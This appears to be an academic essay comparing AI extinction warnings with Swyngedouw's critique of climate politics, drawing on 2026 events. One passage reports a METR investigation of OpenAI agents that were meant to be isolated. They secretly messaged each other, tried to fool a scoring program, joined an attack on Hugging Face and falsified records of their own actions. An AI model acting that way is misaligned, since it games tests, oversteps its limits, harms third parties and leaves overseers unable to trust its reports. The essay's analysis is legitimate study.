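On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to control its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor, and have a committee of its board oversee all of this. The signatories also agreed to meet and set standards together. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes their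 principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

The Accord clearly covers only safeguards. The companies decide what to build, and under the Accord they also write the standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the agreement is not legally enforceable, though its signatories allow that governments might later turn it into rules. It also reports that Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution". Only the president and the companies signed it, whereas a few critics were at least present at Bletchley.

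This closely resembles O'Sullivan's guardians, but fear of extinction explains only part of it. The signatories promise "a safe future for everyone", but the dangers they list are narrower, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and models that hack into systems without permission. The Accord followed reports that AI agents had hacked into systems in this way. Trump presided over the agreement, which leaves most to the owners, but he rejected the talk of doom. Axios reported that month that he thought a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" it.

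He also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. O'Sullivan had complained that people were starting to take "superintelligence" for granted as the next step. The order applies the term, which had referred to a hypothetical future machine, to existing software.

The congressional elections of November 2026 involved two separate arguments about AI, one of them between the funding networks. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and ten of its 17 candidates won, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 won, many of them in safe seats. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, one of the main disagreements between such groups was whether a single national system should override state laws.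 NDTV Profit calls both networks "unabashed promoters of AI". Mouffe would probably see them as rival elites, because neither disputes that private companies should build the technology.

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. Successful candidates in Texas and Ohio drew on voters' unease about data centres, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, argues that this anger had less to do with abstract fears than with electricity bills. Voters who object to higher bills are disputing who should pay for somebody else's gain, and those who want to refuse a data centre are disputing the right to build it.

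HR NEWS also describes a resolution that House progressives introduced on 29 October. It declares that the public should not rescue the companies that created the AI boom if it collapses. The resolution concerns who bears the losses, so it meets the test without mentioning extinction.

The elections are limited evidence. HR NEWS reports that voters don't yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes, and national conditions strongly favored the Democrats. Still, warnings of catastrophe were unusually prominent in 2026, and they didn't stop voters from arguing about who pays for AI and where companies may build it.

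"Moratorium" has meant two opposite things in these years. Republicans in Congress, led by Senator Ted Cruz, wanted a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI companies. Leicht recalls that the coalition against it ranged from artists in Nashville to "doomers" on *War Room*, Steve Bannon's programme. The dispute concerned safeguards, because it was over which government may write the rules, even though some of the people who defeated the moratorium feared extinction.

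The other kind of moratorium would stop the companies. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on the left of the Democratic camp, took up the demand for a pause in a bill that Leicht considers incoherent. He attributes their interest to their older belief that unrestrained corporations threaten humanity, and says safety advocates contributed the warnings about advanced AI. Even if the bill is incoherent, it does not fit the pattern the thesis predicts, because its sponsors cited a danger to everyone to challenge the companies' right to build.

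After the election, Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called to "protect Americans' jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", as Miller and colleagues quote him. Like those who warn of extinction, he wants to protect lives, but he lists them alongside jobs and describes the threat as coming from a few rich people.

Trade unions have mostly sought control over AI without the language of catastrophe. O'Sullivan mentions clauses on algorithmic management, the use of software to give workers orders and assess them. Unions have also sought the right to audit this software and have begun to set up trusts that give workers control of their own data. An audit is a safeguard, while a clause that lets workers refuse a system takes a decision away from the employer, and a data trust involves ownership. These are small gains in particular workplaces, and none affects who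 builds the largest models.

The cases give the thesis limited support. Several of the disputes that went no further than safeguards did involve a danger to everyone, and the campaigns over data centres and workplaces raised the question of control largely without one. But the cases also differ in who took part. Companies, their funders and the White House discussed safeguards when they dealt with each other, whether or not they were frightened. When voters and unions took part, the argument moved towards money and the right to build. Who took part seems to explain the pattern in the table at least as well as fear does, and it better explains the pause bill, which combines fear with a challenge to the companies.

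Ownership of the companies hardly comes up in any of the cases. This may be the hidden dispute, as a supporter of the thesis could say, but Americans also rarely argue about public ownership of banks or car makers, and people don't attribute that to a fear of extinction.

### Agreement on measures without agreement on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that people who fear extinction and people who care about power could often work together without settling their differences, whereas the discussion so far assumes that they compete. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about fundamental reasons still agree on a particular measure. They recommend this when the disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. States agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in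 this way.

Stix and Maas give mixed examples from the history of technology. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists united against missile defences and helped prepare the 1972 American–Soviet treaty that limited them. In 2003, a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology left a caricature of the field, and its researchers lost a chance to influence policy. For AI, Stix and Maas suggest cooperation on military uses, disinformation and research that others could misuse. They also suggest limits on surveillance and manipulation. People concerned with AI's near-term harms would support these limits to protect privacy today, and people concerned with its long-term risks would support them to prevent a future regime from locking in its own values permanently.

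The last example shows how the threat could strengthen a dispute over power. Suppose a union wants a public inspector in AI companies because software is dismissing its members, and a safety researcher wants one because models deceive their developers. Neither has to persuade the other of its reason, and together they have more votes than either has alone. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps already support many of the same policies.

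Stix and Maas worry that quarrels will lead policymakers to treat researchers as "a series of interest groups" instead of a united community of experts. Bristow and colleagues similarly want to prevent AI from becoming politicised, citing the damage that division did to climate and pandemic policy. Mouffe would think this is backwards. A union is an interest group whose best reason for being heard is that its members have something to lose, and it loses that reason when it has to appear as part of a community of experts.

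Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement that leaves reasons aside may also break down when circumstances change, and may cut short a conversation that would have led to a better policy. They admit that their argument assumes urgency. In their view, the worst case is an agreement on vague principles, which hides the differences and changes nothing.

The fight over state AI laws supports the first of these worries. The coalition that Leicht describes won because its members only had to oppose something, and he writes that they have since found little agreement on what to ask for. Agreement without shared reasons seems to work better for stopping a law than for writing one, particularly a law about who should own or profit from AI, where people mostly disagree about the reasons.

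### A ban built on workers' anger

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, go much further in joining extinction to class conflict. They want an enforceable international ban on research into the most advanced AI, and they doubt that fear of extinction can bring it about. Other philosophers had proposed waiting for AI accidents and using them as warnings. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a small accident may look like a fault that engineers can fix, and that a large one may come too late. There may also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

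Unemployment caused by AI would be hard to explain away. Some argue that if AI replaces workers quickly in many countries, labour movements could demand that it be frozen at a level where it no longer threatens jobs. The freeze would "incidentally" protect humanity from extinction. Unions have far more members than AI safety organisations and more experience of acting across borders, and small businesses facing ruin might join them.

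But workers must first be angry enough. Gradual automation would let employers and governments calm discontent with small concessions, and people who lost their jobs one by one might blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that advocates of a ban should allow rapid automation for a time, and perhaps hasten it. In the short run, these advocates would also oppose labour protections, taxes on AI and income support, because such measures ease the effects of automation.

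They call the strategy "ethically dubious" but argue that it is better than exploiting accidents, since most people accept automation as a legitimate way for firms to harm some workers. They also acknowledge that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, raise the risk of war, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. To the objection that dangerous systems might arrive before the backlash, they reply that investors will want to see products that sell, so widespread automation should come first. That is plausible for the companies' current business, but a company that automates its own research might develop dangerous systems before it has replaced many workers elsewhere.

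By the test above, their ban concerns the right to build, and workers would demand it because of who gains from AI. The threat to everyone doesn't hide the conflict between workers and owners, because the plan depends on that conflict. Yet the workers' grievance matters to the plan mainly as a source of pressure. The plan sets in advance what they should demand and for whose sake they should suffer first. In Rancière's terms, the workers contribute only their voice, because somebody else makes the argument.

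The plan would also suffer if it became public. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that people who did nothing to prevent automation would have little credibility when organising its victims. They suggest that some advocates could speed up automation while others build the coalition, and they leave open whether this arrangement could stay secret. A union that learned of it would have good reason to treat the first group as an employer's ally. Unions could instead demand income support and, at the same time, a say over what companies build. They might have less anger to draw on, but they could be open with their members about the strategy.

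## Where the comparison with climate change fails

Swyngedouw developed his argument about climate change, and several of its steps depend on facts about that problem. A misaligned system can act, unlike a gas, but AI also differs from climate change in other ways that affect those steps. Most of these differences make it harder to argue that fear of extinction depoliticises AI, but at least one makes it easier.

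### Evidence

In Swyngedouw's account, the agreement among scientists about climate change is real, but politicians treat it as if it also covered the remedy. Climate scientists have measured the warming and traced it to human activity, and in 2021 the United Nations' climate panel called the human influence unequivocal. Scientists still disagree about how much warming to expect, but the panel puts the likely range for a doubling of CO2 at 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius.

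Researchers who write about AI escaping human control are nowhere near that. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) surveyed the peer-reviewed literature on the subject. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic journals, for terms such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI" and got 233 hits. Removing duplicates and reading abstracts left 110 papers, and they then dropped 29 that did not fit. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81. They asked how the papers define AI and its risks, how they estimate time and probability, and which economic and political conditions they consider.

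The estimates are hard to reconcile. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another suggests that a certain way of building AI systems could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. A third argues that AI cannot keep improving at the accelerating pace the catastrophe requires, because hardware and research are running into limits. Bareis and colleagues object to calculating such figures at all, because doing so makes people look like experts who can compute the future. They also found that many papers assume, without showing how, that AI will become conscious or self-aware. They conclude that the risks are closer to "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have, than to futures that policymakers should prioritise.

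The review shows that much of this literature is weak, but not that the danger is small. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, for instance, doesn't require a conscious machine, only a capable one with the wrong goals. The reviewers also judged the papers largely by their assumptions and rhetoric, and their search ended almost two years before the most relevant event.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. Some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently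 to learn how the scoring worked. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had done so on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. As far as METR could tell, the check they were mainly trying to evade did not exist.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructed this in six days at OpenAI. There was so much material that they had AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", do much of the reading. Even so, they have good evidence that agents cooperated against their instructions, harmed a real company and tried to hide it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has counted 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents defied their users, escaped from a test or reported false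 results.

The break-in at Hugging Face does not show that AI could end humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. People who fear extinction would answer that they have always expected trouble to come from a system that pursues an ordinary goal by means nobody approved. One of the investigators, giving a personal opinion on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". That may be right, but climate scientists have a physical theory that connects today's warming with warming at higher greenhouse gas concentrations, and nobody has a comparable theory that connects the break-in with extinction.

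So there is little scientific agreement about AI for politicians to stretch, which weakens Swyngedouw's argument at that step, but a political consensus is still possible. Bareis and colleagues report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023, four months after the Center for AI Safety published it. She and the statement's other readers had to trust its signatories. When nobody can measure a danger, the standing of the experts who warn of it probably matters more, which would make Swyngedouw's complaint about trusting neutral experts stronger.

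### Cause

Nearly everyone who drives, heats a home or eats meat causes some emissions, which makes it easy to spread the guilt so widely that nobody is held responsible. In the lecture that ECPS reported, Swyngedouw objected that climate policy encourages this individual guilt, although the richest 0.1 per cent each emit more than 200 tonnes of CO2 a year. He also said that emissions follow economic growth almost perfectly, so cutting them would disturb the whole economy. Several European countries have cut emissions while their economies grew, but he replied that increases elsewhere, which sustain the world's consumption, offset those cuts.

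The most advanced AI models come from a handful of firms, and compute thresholds already single these firms out. A bus driver may use a chatbot, but nobody can plausibly claim that she helped decide to build it. Campaigners can therefore ask for a great deal without asking most people to change how they live. This weakens one part of the post-political argument, the claim that a common threat hides who is responsible.

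However, the small number of firms also makes Swyngedouw's last step easier in AI than it ever was in climate policy. In that step, recognised stakeholders take over a problem and manage it among themselves. The White House Accord needed the signatures of the president and six company leaders, and no government could settle the world's emissions with so few. Whether the industry's concentration politicises the danger depends a good deal on whether outsiders identify the firms before the government invites those firms to help manage it.

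### Distribution

Climate change already harms some people badly and others hardly at all, so warning that it threatens "all of us" misrepresents who is in danger. In Swyngedouw's *Titanic* comparison, many of the rich had lifeboats, but nobody would escape an AI that killed everyone. The same warning about such an AI would be literally true, even though it would fit Swyngedouw's first mark.

He would probably still say that "humanity" is a fiction, as he did in the 2025 lecture, where he cited Gaza and Ukraine as evidence of a divided world. This objection is weaker against warnings of extinction than against calls for a shared climate policy, because people don't have to form a community to die of the same cause.

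But existential risk also includes a tyranny that nobody can overturn, which the tyrant presumably wouldn't regard as a catastrophe. The loss of jobs and the concentration of power would also leave some people much better off. Anyone who talks about "existential risk from AI" can therefore shift, perhaps without noticing, from a harm that spares nobody to one that would make a few people extraordinarily powerful. The objection that "all of us" hides a conflict is as strong for the second kind of harm as it is for climate change.

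Even when everyone would suffer the same loss, the gamble is unequal. Suppose a company's new model has a small chance of killing everyone and a large chance of making its owners rich. A nurse in Lagos who owns no shares runs the same risk as the chief executive, stands to gain much less, and had no vote on whether to take it. A follower of Swyngedouw could say this while accepting that extinction would be universal. The point is much easier to make about a danger that somebody is paid to create than about one that arrives by itself, like an asteroid.

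Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, considers the same inequality in AI's benefits and asks "Who gets to be saved?" Futurists have promised that people will upload their minds or leave the planet, but Thelot expects that only those who can afford the technology would do either. Current systems give some reason to suspect this, since facial recognition misidentifies Black and brown faces and hiring software excludes disabled applicants.

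### The people who give the warning

Fossil fuel companies publicly disputed climate science for decades, whereas the heads of leading AI companies have signed the warning about extinction, written essays about it and, in Amodei's case, asked for a slower pace. The people who would have to be restrained are helping to describe the danger. Swyngedouw's account of stakeholders who manage a problem from within therefore fits AI better than it fits the history of climate policy.

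Bareis and colleagues think AI companies profit from apocalyptic framing. When a firm that builds AI says that AI may escape control, politicians and journalists are certain to listen, and talk of human-level AI helps raise the firm's value. They recommend asking whether the author of any warning has a personal, financial or political interest in the attention. This test is sensible, but they apply it loosely. For example, they say that Marc Andreessen's ties to the US vice-president helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Andreessen promises abundance in his manifesto if governments stay out of the way. An investor has at least as much to gain from calling the product harmless.

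The order of events also counts against the idea that companies invented the fear to sell their products. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor writes that Yudkowsky's predictions of imminent superintelligence inspired Altman, Musk and Amodei to create their companies. Landau-Taylor, who is sceptical about the danger, finds this ironic. Altman said something similar on Twitter in 2023. Fear of AI seems to have helped build the firms that develop it, whereas fear of climate change helped build a solar industry that competes with fossil fuels.

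The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what management from within can look like even when everyone behaves well. OpenAI invited the investigators, gave them unusually wide access and could redact confidential information before publication. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at roughly $400,000. It says that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. METR's candour is admirable, but a watchdog in this position has to think about whether it will be invited back. Swyngedouw made much the same complaint about the Kyoto Protocol.

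This difference strengthens the case for AI most clearly, with two reservations. First, some fossil fuel companies later changed their approach, and in 2015 six European oil and gas firms asked governments to put a price on carbon, so the contrast is partly between early and late climate politics. Second, a manufacturer's warning is also an admission that its opponents can use. People who sued tobacco companies had to find internal documents to prove that the firms knew of the harm, while campaigners against AI developers can quote the chief executives' own essays.

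### Redemption

Swyngedouw's climate apocalypse promises nothing except that life may go on. With AI, people often expect paradise and extinction from the same machine.

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) traces the hopeful half of this to early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. He identifies three elements in that thought: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular science books about robots and AI, especially those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. These writers are alienated by the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. They expect machines to overtake human intelligence soon, at a moment they call the Singularity, after which people will copy their minds into machines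 and live for ever. Moravec even expects simulations good enough to bring back the dead.

Geraci and Robinson (2019) write in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that the influence extends to the order of events. Some Christians expect Jesus to reign on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction, and the AI authors promise an earthly paradise before machines replace biological life. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) traces the spread of these ideas from books to *Rolling Stone*, US government reports and the founding of a Singularity University in California.

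Geraci uses "apocalyptic" differently from Swyngedouw. The writers he studied mostly announced good news, and few gave warnings. But much of their hope survives in the warnings about AI. In Yudkowsky's view, as Palladium summarises it, a superintelligence will exterminate humanity unless researchers align it completely at the first attempt, in which case it will create a permanent utopia. Amodei wants to slow AI development and also expects AI to cure most major diseases. Thelot divides the story into six stages: a flawed world, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, rescue and utopia. In the AI version, the technologist who solves the alignment problem takes the role God has in the religious version.

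The resemblance doesn't support Thelot's inference that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. A pandemic forecast also has a prophecy, a tribulation and a rescue by experts, and people should judge it by what is known about the virus.

Swyngedouw's description plainly fails here, because people who imagine a paradise after the danger can argue about more than how to postpone the end, but his conclusion may still hold. In the ancient texts, God defeats the forces of evil that make good people suffer, so their oppressors stood to lose. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts, technology defeats the limits of the body, and no ruler or employer loses anything. Both also think the change is inevitable. Kurzweil derives it from what he calls a law of accelerating returns, so on his account nobody has to choose it. The promised rescue also comes from the AI industry's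 own product, which gives people a reason to let the industry continue, whereas few people expect coal to solve climate change.

On the other hand, people can try to hold those who make promises about AI to their word. If AI is going to produce abundance, a voter may reasonably ask who will own it, a question that a climate campaigner who offers only the absence of disaster never raises. Geraci also gives a reason to doubt that the promise is a fixed part of thinking about AI. He argues that in Japan, Buddhist and Shinto ideas let people welcome robots into ordinary life, and even into religious ritual, without any hope of escaping the body. Geraci and Robinson report Syed Mustafa Ali's criticism that Geraci's work misses the history and politics of race and colonialism. That criticism would push the study of these stories towards Thelot's question of who is to be saved.

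### Remedy

Carbon markets let the fossil fuel industry keep operating if it pays for its emissions. A ban on superintelligence would stop AI companies from doing part of what they say they plan to do, even if it left their current products alone. Swyngedouw's objection to carbon markets therefore doesn't apply to the ban, which weakens the case for extending his critique to AI risk.

The contrast between carbon trading and proposed AI bans weakens the comparison with climate change less than it seems to, because governments have adopted carbon trading, while campaigners have only requested the AI bans. Climate campaigners have also asked for bans, for instance on new coal mines and oil fields, and Germany has legislated an end to coal power. The AI rules in force require companies to report, test and publish, but let them train whatever they like. Adopted AI policy therefore looks at least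 as favorable to its industry as carbon trading does.

The demand for a ban also has a different history. Palladium describes how, after the First World War, politicians feared that bombing would destroy civilisation. Britain's parliament debated disarmament in 1932, and Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, wanted to put civil aviation under international control because he saw no defence against attack from the air. Stanley Baldwin thought that only abolishing flying would be enough, but that people would never give up an invention. The great powers did agree to limit their warships. Landau-Taylor notes that every such fear since has come with calls for world government over the dangerous technology.

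Arms control is a closer precedent for a superintelligence ban than a carbon market is, and it suggests a limit to what the ban would change. Shipbuilders lost some orders under a treaty on warships but kept their yards. The treaty raised a real dispute over control, about who may build a particular thing, but it hardly addressed who owns the means to build it.

| Difference | Climate change | AI | Part of Swyngedouw's argument affected | Effect on the case for AI |
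|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Scientists have measured and attributed the warming | Experts dispute extinction; some incidents are well documented | Scientific agreement turns into political agreement | Weakens it |
| Cause | Almost everyone emits | A few firms train the largest models | The culprits disappear | Weakens it, though a few firms can bargain more easily |
| Distribution | Unequal harm, already under way | Extinction would spare nobody; lost jobs and concentrated power would not fall on all alike | "Humanity" hides the differences between victims | Weakens it for extinction only |
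| Who warns | The industry long disputed the science | Some company heads issue the warnings | Recognised stakeholders take over | Strengthens it |
| Redemption | None | Promised abundance | The end is always near and nothing lies beyond it | Contradicts his description, partly supports his conclusion |
| Remedy | Carbon markets | A ban, so far only a demand | The remedy preserves the industry | Weakens it for the ban, not for the rules in force |

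### What the comparison gets right

Swyngedouw's second mark, a danger set apart from society, carries over to AI very well. Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the 81 papers they reviewed considers the conditions under which people build AI. The authors treat AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities grow on their own, much as some writers on climate treat nature as a force that strikes from outside. The reviewers note that no paper started from the international struggle over chips, financial bubbles or the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few hands, among other things. They acknowledge that critics of the field seem to publish elsewhere, so their finding is better evidence of what these journals print than of what scholars think.

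They did find one paper that turned the fear against the economic order. In it, Leggett compares an AI beyond human control to the market economy, a machine that people built, that already manipulates them, and whose only goal is a return to capital. This is a rare example of how Swyngedouw would presumably like people to use apocalyptic language, and Leggett could do it in the field's ordinary vocabulary.

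The comparison also holds for how such warnings spread. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor groups climate change and AI with nuclear war, overpopulation and pollution. In each case, he argues, careful thinkers first describe how a catastrophe could happen in principle, then popularisers drop the conditions and say that it will happen soon. The public remembers that respectable experts are worried but forgets exactly what they said. He gives the Doomsday Clock as an example. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set it at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 to warn of nuclear war, and first cited the risk from AI in 2024. Swyngedouw's joke that it is always five minutes to midnight applies almost literally to the AI warning.

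Landau-Taylor also says that people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse after twenty or thirty years and move on to the next one. He treats this as a reason for scepticism, which is only partly fair, because people averted some of the dangers on his list out of fear. For example, he credits air scrubbers and other new equipment with ending the smog, and he mentions that wealthy countries made them compulsory in the 1970s. He also makes some claims about the climate, such as that the fear has largely passed, more confidently than his evidence allows. But he concedes that each prediction should be examined on its merits, and his account of how warnings lose their conditions doesn't depend on any of the warnings being false.

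The two dangers are also physically connected. Swyngedouw mentioned AI in the 2025 lecture, but he discussed its electricity use, not the risk of extinction. ECPS reports that he cited the industry's rapidly growing demand for energy, which its corporate backers are arranging to meet partly with nuclear power, as an example of moving a problem around without solving it. He also spoke of the coltan in electronic devices, much of which comes from mines in Central Africa where militias often run the work. In these mines, the harm from AI has a location and a supply chain, as the harm from oil does. The residents who tried to stop data centres in 2026 were mostly objecting to AI's physical effects, and they could do so without deciding how likely extinction is.
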